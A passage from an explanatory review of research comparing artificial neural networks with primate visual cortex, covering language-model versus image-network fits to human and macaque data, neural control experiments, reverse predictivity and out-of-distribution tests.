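|---|---|---|
| Only the other species | about 0% | about 0% |
| Only the image network | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Only the language model | 14.6% | about 0% |
| Other species and image network | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Other species and language model | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| Image network and language model | about 0% | 13.1% |
| All three | 46.6% | 38.2% |

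The percentages in each column are shares of what the three predictors explain together, which is less than a perfect model could explain. In the human column, 67% (8.3 + 12.1 + 46.6) is shared with macaque IT and at least one of the models. Conwell and colleagues call the other 33% uniquely human. They reasoned that if language accounted for the difference between the species, the language model should explain more of this part than the image network does, but the language model explained slightly less.

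Conwell and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2024 by a different method. They found that macaque IT predicted human voxels with an average correlation of 0.25, then tested how well models predicted what was left over. Image networks predicted this remainder at 0.187 and language models at only 0.095.

The 33% labelled "uniquely human" includes anything that 394 units in five animals failed to predict, so recordings from more of IT would probably reduce it. The individual shares are also rough, despite being reported to decimal places. In the macaque column, the language model's shares add up to 77% of the explained variance and the image network's to 75%, although image networks had clearly higher average scores for IT. This may be because Conwell and colleagues picked the two models for how well they predicted human cortex, so the image network may not have been the best one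 for macaques.

One result in the table does fit the language view. The language model's own share is 14.6% in humans and about zero in macaques. If learning a language adds something to human visual cortex that macaque IT and image networks lack, it should appear in this share.

### How far the inference goes

Conwell and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, an effect that holds in both humans and macaques can't be due to having or learning a language. They call this argument the "monkey razor". They suggest that the match reflects the statistical structure of the visual world. A visual system can learn this structure from images, and people's descriptions of the world reflect some of it. This is close to the convergence view, and they cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in support. They also caution that image networks and language models may resemble each other partly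 because their internet training data overlap.

Conwell and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2024 workshop paper that the match "is not due to" language, and changed this to "not necessarily due to" in the 2025 version. The weaker wording is right. The macaque result shows that a brain without language can match a language model, so the match alone is not evidence that language has shaped vision. But the result doesn't rule out an effect of language in people. Suppose learning words sharpened a few distinctions in human visual cortex, adding 5% to the variance a language model can explain. The model would still predict responses in both species well because of the variance they share, and a general similarity between the two sets of scores would hide the 5%.

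The captions already reflect what a person saw in the photograph and chose to mention. When caption embeddings predict macaque IT, this partly shows that humans and macaques pick out many of the same things in a picture, such as people and animals. The macaque result is still evidence that the match doesn't require a brain with language, but the captions weaken the idea that language models arrived at a brain-like representation of scenes on their own. Machine-written captions have the same problem because the networks that write them learned from human text.

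The macaque and human experiments also differ in timing. The main macaque analysis covers the first 150 milliseconds after a photograph appears. The human participants saw each photograph for three seconds, and fMRI adds up the activity over that time, including signals that later areas send back to visual cortex. If the language system influences human vision through such signals, fMRI would record the effect but could not separate it from the initial response.

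The scores for early visual areas suggest that the recording method may explain some of the difference between humans and macaques. Relative to image networks, language models did better in humans than in macaques, both in high-level cortex (91% against 77%) and in early areas (53% against 31%). Few researchers would expect language to organise V1, so a likelier cause is that a voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons. This blurs the fine visual detail that captions leave out, which would reduce the image networks' advantage in every area. Feedback could also produce this pattern, and the macaque V1 figure comes from one animal, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to treat the larger image-network advantage in macaque IT as evidence of how language affects human cortex. Conwell and colleagues also note that their macaques had seen far less of the world than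 the human participants had.

### What a caption has to contain

Another way to test the role of language is to find out which properties of a caption affect the match. Bavaresco and colleagues measured several properties of the six sets of captions they compared. For "visualness", they added up published ratings, from 0 to 5, of how strongly people experience each word's meaning through sight. For fluency, they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower perplexity means more fluent text. The fourth column shows visualness divided by the number of words.

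| Caption source | Average words | Visualness | Visualness per word | Adjectives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (people) | 11 | 28 | 2.5 | 7% | 134 |
| Phi-4 | 11 | 29 | 2.6 | 6% | 50 |
| LLaVA | 13 | 37 | 2.8 | 8% | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28 | 70 | 2.5 | 12% | 19 |
| Pixtral | 31 | 74 | 2.4 | 12% | 15 |
| Molmo | 37 | 93 | 2.5 | 16% | 13 |

The three longest sets of captions gave the best encoding scores. Qwen2.5-VL's scored highest in body areas, Pixtral's in face areas and Molmo's in place areas. These captions are no more visual per word than COCO's, but they contain more visual words in total and a larger share of adjectives. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the small advantage of Phi-4's captions, which are as short as COCO's, to fluency.

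The extra detail helped less consistently under RSA. When Qwen3 Embedding encoded the captions, four of the five machine-written sets matched place areas significantly less well than the COCO captions did. This may be because RSA, unlike regression, cannot down-weight details that a place area does not respond to.

A caption predicts visual cortex better when it describes more fully what the scene looks like. Conwell and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shoham, Broday-Dvir, Malach and Yovel as showing that language models' success in predicting visual cortex does not extend to more abstract conceptual features of an image. For example, "a tall iron tower above a city" is a visual description, while "a monument built for a world's fair" is more abstract. If visual cortex had taken on the format of language in general, the more abstract kind of description should predict its responses too.

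*Using Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Visual and Semantic Information* (Shoham, Grosbard and colleagues, 2024) examines people's judgements rather than their visual cortex. It uses networks trained on images, text or image-text pairs to separate the visual and semantic parts of people's mental representations of familiar faces and objects. The visual part was larger when people were looking at the pictures, and the semantic part was larger when they recalled them from memory. This fits a visual system that mostly represents appearance while people look, with meaning playing a larger part when the picture is gone. It also suggests that NSD's memory task may have encouraged a more semantic response than plain viewing would.

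Language models fail to match early visual cortex because captions do not describe edges, but other kinds of text can do better. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tries to describe in words what 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4 respond to. For each neuron, the researchers used a network fitted to the recordings to find the 15 ImageNet photographs that should drive it most and the 15 that should drive it least. A language model then summarised the difference, and an image generator made new pictures from descriptions based on that summary. According to the fitted network, the new pictures drove more than 96% of the neurons harder than 95% of natural images do. Random ImageNet photographs reached that level for only 10% of neurons. Nobody showed the new pictures to the animals, so the result depends on the fitted network being right. If it is, words can describe what a V1 neuron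 prefers in an animal without language, so being describable in words is very little evidence that a brain area is language-like.

Image models can also predict responses in the brain's language areas. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) took the main nouns and verbs of sentences, such as "boy" and "pancakes", and gave pictures of them to image networks trained without any language. The embeddings of these pictures predicted the language areas' responses to the sentences nearly as well as language models' embeddings of the same words did. It is more natural to explain this by words and pictures carrying much of the same information about the world than by the language areas using a visual format. The same explanation applies equally to the match between language models and visual cortex.

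### Where language models do better

The language model's own share in human cortex was small, but it was larger in anterior and lateral areas, especially the body area EBA. The image network's own share was larger further back. Other comparisons found a similar pattern. According to Chen and colleagues, the advantage Wang and colleagues found for caption training shrank when they compared two networks trained on the same 15 million images, and what remained was mainly in the EBA and the face area FFA. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) separates two routes through visual cortex, one along the underside of the brain and one along its side. Image networks match both, while language models match mainly the one along the side.

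Conwell and colleagues suggest that the EBA represents how bodies and objects are arranged in relation to one another, and that some of this may be unique to humans. Captions contain a lot of this information because they usually describe what people are doing, but seeing who is doing what does not obviously require words. According to *Mind captioning*, evidence is growing that lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which is outside the language network, encodes interactions between people and objects and who is acting on whom. Grammar is also unlikely to explain the advantage, because Doerig and colleagues' scrambled captions matched the brain about as well as intact ones.

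Rong, Gifford and colleagues (2025) also found that combining an image network with a language model predicted people's EEG responses to pictures of objects better than either did alone. The image network was CORnet-S, a fairly shallow classifier, so the language model may have supplied information that a stronger image network would already have had. Jozwik et al. (2023) similarly found that easily named object parts and categories explain activity in higher-level cortex that vision networks do not explain. But parts such as wheels and handles are also visible, so this does not show that the activity depends on their names.

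In *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks*, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024) looked for places in the brain where caption training helps models predict activity. They recorded from 1,090 electrode sites inside the brains of seven epilepsy patients, aged 4 to 19, who were watching a feature film. They used the film frame and dialogue at each spoken word and each cut between scenes to predict the activity around that moment. Their most controlled comparison used two vision transformers with the same architecture and training images. One learned only from the images, with SimCLR, and the other also learned from their captions.

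The caption-trained network predicted activity significantly better at 218 sites (20%) around spoken words and at 73 sites (7%) around scene cuts. Only 28 sites showed this advantage for both. In a comparison of many networks, a site counted only if a model combining vision and language beat every model limited to one of them, and just 12 sites passed this test for both words and cuts. The figure in the paper's abstract, 141 sites (13%), is the average of the four looser counts.

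The largest cluster of sites was around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, in areas that earlier studies had linked to combining vision and language. These areas are mostly outside what alignment studies count as high-level visual cortex. The patients were also listening to dialogue, and the advantage appeared about three times as often around words as around cuts. The study is therefore good evidence that some parts of the brain combine what people see and hear, but it provides little evidence on whether language shapes the response to a silent photograph.

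*Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features* reports both visual and semantic signals in ventral temporal cortex, a visual area, based on recordings from 5,143 channels inside people's brains as they viewed pictures of objects. But "semantic" there covers any knowledge of what a thing is, and macaques, which lack language, also have such knowledge of familiar things.

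### Damage between vision and language

The strongest evidence that language affects human visual cortex comes from people with brain damage. Chen and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 networks: CLIP, trained with captions; a classifier, trained with labels; and MoCo, trained on images alone. Using RSA, they found that CLIP still matched ventral visual cortex after accounting for the other two networks in all four of their datasets. In the three larger datasets, the effect was stronger in the left hemisphere, where most people's language areas are. It was about equally strong in 26 hearing people who named pictures aloud and 32 people, deaf from an early age, who named them in sign language.

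CLIP's training images also differed from the other networks', so these comparisons alone can't show that language is the cause. The second part of the study avoids this problem by keeping the networks the same and comparing brains. Thirty-three stroke patients with intact ventral visual cortex viewed grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each is normally red. Chen and colleagues used a diffusion scan to estimate the condition of the fibres linking ventral visual cortex to six language areas.

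Patients with more damage to the fibres leading to the left angular gyrus, a language area in the parietal lobe, had visual responses that matched CLIP less well and MoCo better. The fibres' condition correlated with the match at 0.41 for CLIP and −0.51 for MoCo, after controlling for the total size of the damage. The corresponding fibres to the right angular gyrus showed no such relationship. CLIP's larger training set alone would not explain why its advantage depends on this connection.

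There are three reasons for caution. The result was significant for only one of the six connections (p = 0.020), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for six tests. The 14 pictures give only 91 pairs for RSA. The patients also had to recall an object's usual colour from a grey picture, so the language system may contribute more to this task than to ordinary viewing. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that knowledge of objects in visual cortex depends on a connection with the language system. This is not independent support, because the two teams overlap and the fruit and vegetable data come from Liu and colleagues' project.

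Chen and colleagues' result is compatible with the macaque one. Most of what a language model predicts in visual cortex can come from structure that humans and macaques share, with signals from the language system making small adjustments to the human response. Chen and colleagues themselves mention the macaque finding as support for the rival explanation that CLIP captures relations that are not specific to language. For example, hammers and hands occur together both in sentences and in what people see and do.

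Language clearly matters in one part of visual cortex. Writing is too recent for evolution to have prepared an area for reading, yet literate adults have the visual word form area. Vision Sciences Society's *The influence of language in higher-level visual cortex* (2025), a symposium programme, describes how learning to read and to put what we see into words changes the organisation of the brain. It adds that researchers still disagree about whether the language-like activity in the ventral stream is purely feedback from elsewhere. However, the visual word form area's response to written words is a poor guide to the FFA or PPA, because written words are the only images whose meaning depends entirely on language.

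### Separating the caption from the picture

In everyday photographs, scenes with similar captions usually look similar, so an image network and a language model make many of the same predictions. A better test would use pictures for which this isn't true. For example, a wedding and a funeral have different captions but can both show rows of people in formal clothes facing the front of a church, while a photograph and a rough sketch of a dog on a sofa have the same caption but look very different. Researchers could select a few hundred such pictures so that the similarities between captions are uncorrelated with the similarities in a strong image network, show them to people and macaques, and measure how much the captions add to the network's predictions of brain responses.

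If the captions added nothing in either species, the match on ordinary photographs would come from appearance. If they added about the same in both, visual cortex would represent something beyond the image network's features, but language would not be the reason. A gain in humans alone would be harder to interpret, because it could come from knowledge that macaques lack rather than from language. A person could know the difference between a wedding and a funeral without having words for it.

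A training study could separate the effects of words from those of knowledge. Two groups of adults would learn to sort the same unfamiliar objects into the same two classes, one group by learning a name for each class and the other by learning what the objects do, without names. Researchers would scan both groups before and after training. If the two classes' activity patterns in visual cortex became more distinct only in the group that learned names, that would be direct evidence that words reshape high-level vision. If they became equally distinct in both groups, the cause would be learning the classes, which macaques can also do.

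## Tests built to separate the networks from the brain

Networks that rely on different features can get the same score on natural photographs, so researchers have built tests to tell them apart. Some tests change the pictures, and others predict the network's responses from the brain's instead of the reverse. Many use macaques, because researchers can fit a model to a neuron's responses one day and test it on the same neuron the next.

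### Making neurons fire at a chosen rate

If an encoding model captures what a neuron responds to, researchers should be able to use it to design pictures that make the neuron fire more or less. According to the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, Bashivan and colleagues used a network to generate texture-like patterns that made sites in macaque V4 fire 39% faster than the maximum for natural pictures. This showed that such control is possible, but not whether networks with similar prediction scores can control neurons equally well.

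In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, meaning one that had undergone adversarial training. In this training, an algorithm repeatedly searches for the tiny change to a picture that most damages the network's answer, and the network then learns from the altered picture.

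The team recorded from face-selective patches of IT while two macaques viewed NSD photographs. For each recording site, they used 800 photographs to fit two encoding models, one for each network. At many sites, the two models predicted the responses to other photographs almost equally well. The team then picked ten photographs and the five most reliable sites. For each of these sites, each model produced 11 altered versions of every photograph. The model predicted that these versions would move the site's firing in regular steps, from well below its response to the original to well above it. The animals saw the altered pictures the next day.

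If a model is right about a site, the site's firing should rise steadily across the 11 versions. In the first monkey, the correlation between predicted and measured firing averaged 0.855 for pictures made with the robust network and 0.470 for those made with the standard one. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's pictures mostly strengthened the contours of faces, while the standard network's pictures changed textures such as hair and fur. IT therefore seems to provide a real case of the sceptics' example, in which a network detects fur while the brain responds to shape.

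The project has since grown to include recordings from V3, V4 and the front part of IT in five macaques, and ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*). All but AlexNet predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. Only the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently produced pictures that changed the neurons' firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The team's latest account, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), describes target firing rates both within the neurons' normal range and far beyond it.

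The two-network comparison used only five sites per monkey, in face patches and chosen for their reliability. The correlations also don't show whether the neurons' responses rose as much as predicted. But the gap between the networks is large and appeared in both animals, so control tests reveal something that an ordinary alignment score doesn't. The result is mainly evidence against the strong form of the convergence view. If capable networks had all learned the brain's features, pictures made with either network should have worked about equally well. The result is also a problem for the task-learning view, because it shows that two networks with the same architecture can both recognise objects and still rely on different features.

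### Why a good predictor can fail at control

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, use a simplified linear model to explain the gap between predicting brain responses and controlling them. Prediction multiplies the fitted weights by the features of natural images, while control changes an image in the direction of the weights. If a feature hardly varies among natural images, its weight can be badly wrong without harming prediction, but the error can ruin control.

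Suppose a neuron responds only to coarse shape. Across natural photographs, the shape feature has a standard deviation of 1, and an uncorrelated fine-texture feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. A regression correctly gives shape a weight of 1 but wrongly gives texture a weight of b. The correlation between the model's predictions and the neuron's noise-free response is 1/√(1 + 0.01b²), which stays close to 1 because texture varies so little.

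To raise the predicted response most efficiently, the researchers would change texture by b units for every unit of change in shape. The predicted response then rises by 1 + b², but the neuron's actual response rises by only 1.

| Mistaken weight on texture, b | Correlation on natural photographs | Real rise as a share of the predicted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.995 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 10% |

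In the last row, the model would pass almost any benchmark, but 90% of the change it predicts would not occur. The neuron's noise could also easily hide the small real change, which would lower the correlation across the 11 pictures.

Such errors are common because the data barely constrain the weights on weak features, meaning those that vary little. In ordinary regression, the error in each weight is roughly proportional to the noise divided by how much the feature varies. A ridge penalty reduces these errors but doesn't remove them, and a network layer may have thousands of weak directions whose errors add up. Wang and colleagues also use random matrix theory to predict which directions will be most error-prone, given the number of images, the number of features and the neuron's noise.

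The theory accounts for two more of the team's findings. Networks that fail at control tend to change fine detail, where natural images vary least. Some of these networks can still predict which of another network's pictures will drive a neuron. In the example, if another network altered only the shape in a picture, the model in the last row would predict the neuron's response correctly.

On this theory, failure at control is weaker evidence against the network than it first appears, because the network may contain the right features and the regression may have combined them badly. In that case, fitting the regression on more images should improve control, and so should keeping the altered pictures close to natural ones. Adversarial training probably helps because it makes a network less responsive to fine changes, which leaves the regression fewer misleading directions to use. The theory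 is a bigger problem for researchers who treat the fitted weights as a description of what a neuron responds to, since two very different sets of weights can predict equally well.

### Images synthesised for human brain areas

An easier version of the test has succeeded in human brain areas. The Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* (2026), a conference programme, describes an experiment by Henderson, Luo and colleagues. They used an encoding model of human fMRI responses to steer a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images, so that each image was designed to strongly activate a chosen area. They then scanned 12 people whose data had not been used to fit the encoding model.

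The images activated the targeted areas and produced significantly stronger category preferences in them than natural images did. Henderson and colleagues could also activate the two face areas, the OFA and the FFA, separately, which is the most informative result because any picture of a face would activate both. In the scene area OPA, they found a gradient from back to front that seemed to reflect properties such as distance and whether a scene was indoors or outdoors.

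This need not conflict with the macaque results, because the human test required a strong response from a whole area, whereas the macaque test required 11 graded levels at a single site. Diffusion models also produce natural-looking pictures, and according to the regression theory, fitted models should be most reliable on such pictures. Prince and colleagues deliberately avoided using such a generator, so any mistaken features in their encoding models fully affected the pictures.

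Beyond an ordinary score, the human experiment shows that predictions carry over to new people and to pictures nobody has seen before. That counts against the most extreme sceptical position, that the fit is only an accident of one dataset. It doesn't answer the main sceptical argument, because natural-looking animals still have fur. The experiment also doesn't rank the networks, because it tested images from one method and did not compare several encoding models.

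### Changes too small to notice

Another test measures how much a model's prediction shifts when a picture changes only slightly. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted encoding models of the FFA, EBA and PPA to data from four NSD participants, using 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50. For each picture, they searched for the change that moved the predicted response most while staying too small for people in a pilot experiment to detect.

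The standard networks' prediction scores were nearly identical, but their predictions were fragile. With CLIP's ResNet-50, a barely visible change to one face photograph moved the predicted FFA response far outside the expected range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had little or no effect. Sensitivity to these changes separated the networks much better than prediction scores did. A change designed for one standard network often failed to affect the others, which suggests that the networks rely on different details. The robust networks were much more stable, and changes designed for them also affected other networks and altered the pictures in meaningful ways.

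McNeal and Ratan Murty collected no new brain data. They reasoned that if people can't see a change, a good model of the brain shouldn't respond to it. But Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used nearly invisible changes to drive neurons in macaque IT in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, which gives a reason to doubt this.

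Gaziv and colleagues recorded from about ten IT sites at a time, fitted a network to them overnight and used it to alter new photographs so that the sites' combined activity would shift in a chosen direction and otherwise stay the same. In one example, a site that fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones, while the untargeted sites barely changed. Across four experiments with three monkeys, the shift in the chosen direction was typically 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses, about two and a half times the unintended shift. The researchers also made the activity of six sites trace the letters "MIT" over a series of pictures.

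A large predicted response to a tiny change is therefore a mistake only if the brain doesn't respond by the predicted amount. Here the network overestimated the response. It predicted average shifts of roughly 4 to 10 standard deviations, depending on the direction, though it was mostly right about which directions would be easiest to push. The two studies also measured different things. A voxel pools so many neurons that a change driving a few of them may leave its response almost the same. Scanning people while they view McNeal and Ratan Murty's altered pictures would settle whether the models of the FFA are too sensitive.

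Gaziv and colleagues' result is the hardest so far for sceptics to explain. If a network had only learned things that accompany a neuron's preferred features in photographs, it should not be able to find, for each new photograph, a subtle change that drives one site without driving its neighbours. The overestimates show that the match is partial, but they are not evidence that it is spurious.

### Predicting the network from the neurons

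An ordinary encoding score doesn't reveal network features that the brain lacks. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, looked for such features by predicting each network unit's response from recorded IT neurons. If a network represents pictures as IT does, IT should predict the network about as well as the network predicts IT.

*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an early version of the work, used 288 IT sites in two macaques and the recognition performance of 80 people. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which announced the journal article, puts the number of pictures at 1,320. Each showed one of ten objects, such as a bear, a car or a face, against a background. Another 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic versions.

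Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar replaced the network with neurons from a second monkey, prediction worked equally well in both directions. The asymmetry therefore comes from a difference between networks and brains, not from the method.

Measurement noise could exaggerate the gap, because the reverse regression uses noisy neural responses to predict a network's noise-free ones. The comparison between monkeys doesn't test for this, because both monkeys' responses are noisy. But this noise would affect all the networks and units alike, and Muzellec and Kar found large differences among them. For example, adversarially trained networks were easier to predict from the brain.

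The units that neurons predicted best also matched human and macaque performance on object discrimination more closely than the worst-predicted units did. So the worst-predicted units mattered less, at least for telling these objects apart as primates do. They could have been essential despite being hard to predict, because a feature can matter a great deal while accounting for little variance.

According to *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, greater capacity and training on a single task raise a network's forward score but lower its reverse score. Researchers who choose models by the forward score alone may therefore favour networks with more features that the brain doesn't share. Mineault suggests that networks are less constrained than brains and so learn many brittle features, which work on the training pictures but don't generalise. The better reverse scores of robust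 networks fit this explanation, because adversarial training discourages brittle features.

The asymmetry rules out the strongest reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which networks and the brain end up with the same representation. It leaves room for a small shared core, and Chen and Bonner's universal dimensions amount to one. The asymmetry also weakens the task-learning view, because networks can learn to recognise objects with many features that IT does not seem to use. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* adds a related problem for that view. It compared 38 networks with IT in two macaques that either only looked at the 1,320 pictures or had to discriminate the objects in them. The researchers expected a closer match during the task, because the networks had learned object recognition, but the task reduced the match.

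A similar problem affects the network units that respond selectively to faces, bodies or scenes, which supporters of the task-learning view cite as counterparts of the human areas. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) reports that these units lack the stable response profiles of the human areas. The study also refitted encoding models of the FFA, EBA and PPA without these units, then fitted others with only these units, and found them neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the areas. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle had found that such units could predict the corresponding areas, but they used a readout that allowed only a few connections. With an ordinary regression, a good score for the FFA is little evidence that a network has anything like a face area.

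### Unfamiliar pictures

An encoding model that captures what drives a neuron should also predict its responses to pictures unlike those the model was fitted to. Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, tested this with recordings, mostly from IT, in seven macaques that viewed 8,233 natural pictures over 109 sessions. They held back pictures that were extreme in some simple way, such as the quarter with the highest contrast or the most saturated colours, and fitted the encoding models to the rest. For comparison, they also held back a random quarter.

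All eight networks did worse on the extreme pictures than on the random ones, predicting between 20% and 66% as much of the explainable variance. The lowest figure was for a vision transformer on highly saturated pictures, and the highest was for CLIP on pictures with a high colour temperature. Predictions tended to be worse the further the test pictures were from the nearest pictures used for fitting, measured in the features of a trained network (a rank correlation of −0.45).

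The size of the fall is surprising because these were ordinary photographs. Part of it may come from the design, since pictures chosen from one end of a range may vary less than a random set, and a correlation is usually lower when there is less variation to predict. Still, IT neurons presumably keep responding to the same objects when their colours are more vivid, and the fitted models failed to track those responses.

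A more drastic change is to use pictures that show no recognisable object. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, tested 38 networks with recordings from V4 in three macaques. They fitted the models using pictures of objects on photographic backgrounds, then tested them on similar pictures and on algorithm-generated abstract patterns. For ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was above 0.6 at 85% of sites for the similar pictures, but at only 38% for the patterns.

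When Ren and Bashivan fitted the model to the patterns instead, it predicted responses to other patterns better, but hardly any of its accuracy carried over to the object pictures. The same network could predict a neuron's responses in either setting, but only with different weights. One explanation is that the network's features are only correlated with the neuron's preferred features, and the correlation differs between the two kinds of picture. Another, based on the regression theory, is that each set of pictures leaves many weights undetermined, so the fitted weights work only for that set. Fitting one model to both kinds of picture would help decide between these explanations. If a single set of weights predicted responses to new pictures of both kinds well, the network would probably have the right features.

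A network's ability to recognise objects in unusual pictures did not indicate how well it would predict neurons' responses to the patterns. Robust networks often did better, but greater robustness did not lead to better predictions. Averaging several networks' predictions improved them further, which means that the networks made partly different errors and so had not fully converged.

A companion to the Natural Scenes Dataset contains the same human participants' responses to artificial images. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* reports how well encoding models fitted to responses to the natural photographs predicted responses to both kinds of image. The table gives the share of explainable variance the models predicted, averaged over participants.

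| Area | Natural photographs | Artificial images | Share of the accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 78% | 61% | 78% |
| V2 | 73% | 52% | 72% |
| V3 | 65% | 47% | 72% |
| V4 | 53% | 39% | 73% |

The models lost 20% to 30% of their accuracy, so most of what they had learned about V1 to V4 carried over to very different pictures. That is a fairly good result, but high-level areas may not keep a similar share. Almost any picture contains the edges and simple shapes that drive V1 to V4, but artificial images may not show the things that drive the FFA and PPA. A model that handles edges correctly can also be wrong about what makes a face area respond to a face.

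Cortex, a set of tests described in the Vision Sciences Society programme, provides more direct evidence on the high-level areas. It covers 126 encoding models of the FFA, PPA and EBA, which were tested without refitting on eight fMRI datasets and against the findings of 20 earlier experiments. Models fitted to NSD generalised better than those fitted to smaller datasets, but they did not predict responses to synthetic images or videos. The EBA was harder to predict than the other two areas.

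The models also often failed to reproduce the earlier findings. CLIP's ResNet-50 consistently ranked near the top for prediction, yet it reproduced none of the findings specific to the EBA. Each of the experiments behind those findings deliberately changed a few properties of the pictures, the kind of test Bowers and colleagues had asked for. The result supports their complaint that an average score can hide the failures that matter most to a theory. It also fits poorly with the language view, because caption training seemed to help most in the EBA.

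### Pictures chosen because models disagree

Models fail on extreme or abstract pictures, but they may all fail together, so a more efficient way to choose between them is to look for pictures on which their predictions conflict. The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview with Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, illustrates this with handwritten digits. People and models both classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so these cannot be used to tell which model works as people do. Researchers therefore synthesise an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then ask people what they see. Kriegeskorte calls such images "controversial".

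Prince and colleagues applied the idea to neurons. They made pictures for which the standard ResNet-50 predicted excitation at an IT site and the robust version predicted suppression, and others for which the predictions were reversed. The two networks had predicted responses to natural photographs almost equally well, but on these pictures only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the measured firing.

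Testing models with pictures on which they disagree uses scanning time well, since every picture helps to choose between them. But the method only compares the models tested, and the best of them may still be a poor model of the brain. If all of them shared a mistake, such as relying on fur to recognise animals, they would agree on a furry cushion and the search would miss it. If models that matched the brain equally well in earlier tests score differently on these pictures, their tie was not good evidence for convergence, so the method could weaken that view more than the others. It could also support the convergence view, if researchers searched hard for pictures that divide the best networks and found hardly any.

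The opposite approach is to look for different pictures that produce the same response in a model. These are called metamers, after colours that look identical but are made of different mixtures of light. If a network responds in the same way to a photograph and a meaningless pattern that people can tell apart, it is discarding information that people use. Earlier studies found such discrepancies in networks that did well on ordinary benchmarks. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) extends the method to encoding models of human visual cortex. The study generates pictures that leave the predicted responses of several families of models unchanged, then checks whether the predictions of other families also stay the same. This shows what the models have in common, but only scans of people viewing the pictures could show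 whether the brain shares it.

### Whether both systems change in the same way

An ordinary score also doesn't show which distinctions a network and the brain share. In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) proposes testing them one at a time. If the two share the distinction between inanimate objects and animals, the change in brain activity when going from one to the other, translated into the network's terms, should match the change in the network.

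The calculation for animacy starts with an outside embedding, such as CLIP's embedding of a photograph's captions, in which Kamitani finds the direction that separates animate from inanimate things. For each pair of photographs, one regression converts the difference along that direction into a predicted change in brain activity, and another converts it into a predicted change in the network. A third regression, fitted separately, translates brain activity into network activity. The gap is the distance between the translated brain change and the network change. Kamitani averages the gaps over all pairs, repeats the process from network to brain, and compares each average with the one obtained after shuffling the pairs:

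score = ½ × (gap from brain to network / shuffled gap + gap from network to brain / shuffled gap)

A score of 0 means that the changes match perfectly, and a score of 1 is the level expected by chance.

In a made-up example, pictures vary in horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and colour. The imaginary brain represents all five features, one network represents only the two positions, and another represents only the other three. A standard measure of the best-matching direction gave both networks 0.99, and RSA gave them 0.57 and 0.72. Neither result showed which features a network lacked. On the new score, the first network got 0.02 for each position, which it represents, and about 0.57 for the features it lacks. The second network showed the reverse.

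Kamitani then used fMRI data from five people and three networks (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). Kamitani fitted the regressions using 1,200 photographs and computed the scores from 50 others that each person had seen 35 times. The main analysis was fixed on one person's data before Kamitani applied it to the other four. Animacy had the best average score, at 0.39 (lower is better), and the next best distinction scored 0.52. Simple properties such as brightness matched best between early visual areas and early layers, while animacy and similar distinctions matched best between deeper layers and a region combining the LOC, FFA and PPA.

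These scores need careful interpretation because, in the made-up example, a network in which Kamitani had scrambled all five properties still scored about 0.58 on each, far below the supposed chance level of 1. If something similar happens with real scans, a score of 0.52 may mean very little, and only the animacy result looks solid. Because all the regressions are linear, the animacy score essentially measures whether one direction in brain activity translates into one direction in the network, however many pairs of photographs are averaged.

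Most networks and human high-level cortex were also already known to agree on animacy, so the result does little to weaken any of the four views. It favours a selective match over a general one, which fits the idea of a small shared core. A sceptic could still object that animals differ from objects in many ways at once, and that the photographs in each pair showed different things. A stricter test would show people two versions of one photograph that differ in a single property, and compare the change in brain activity with the change in the network.
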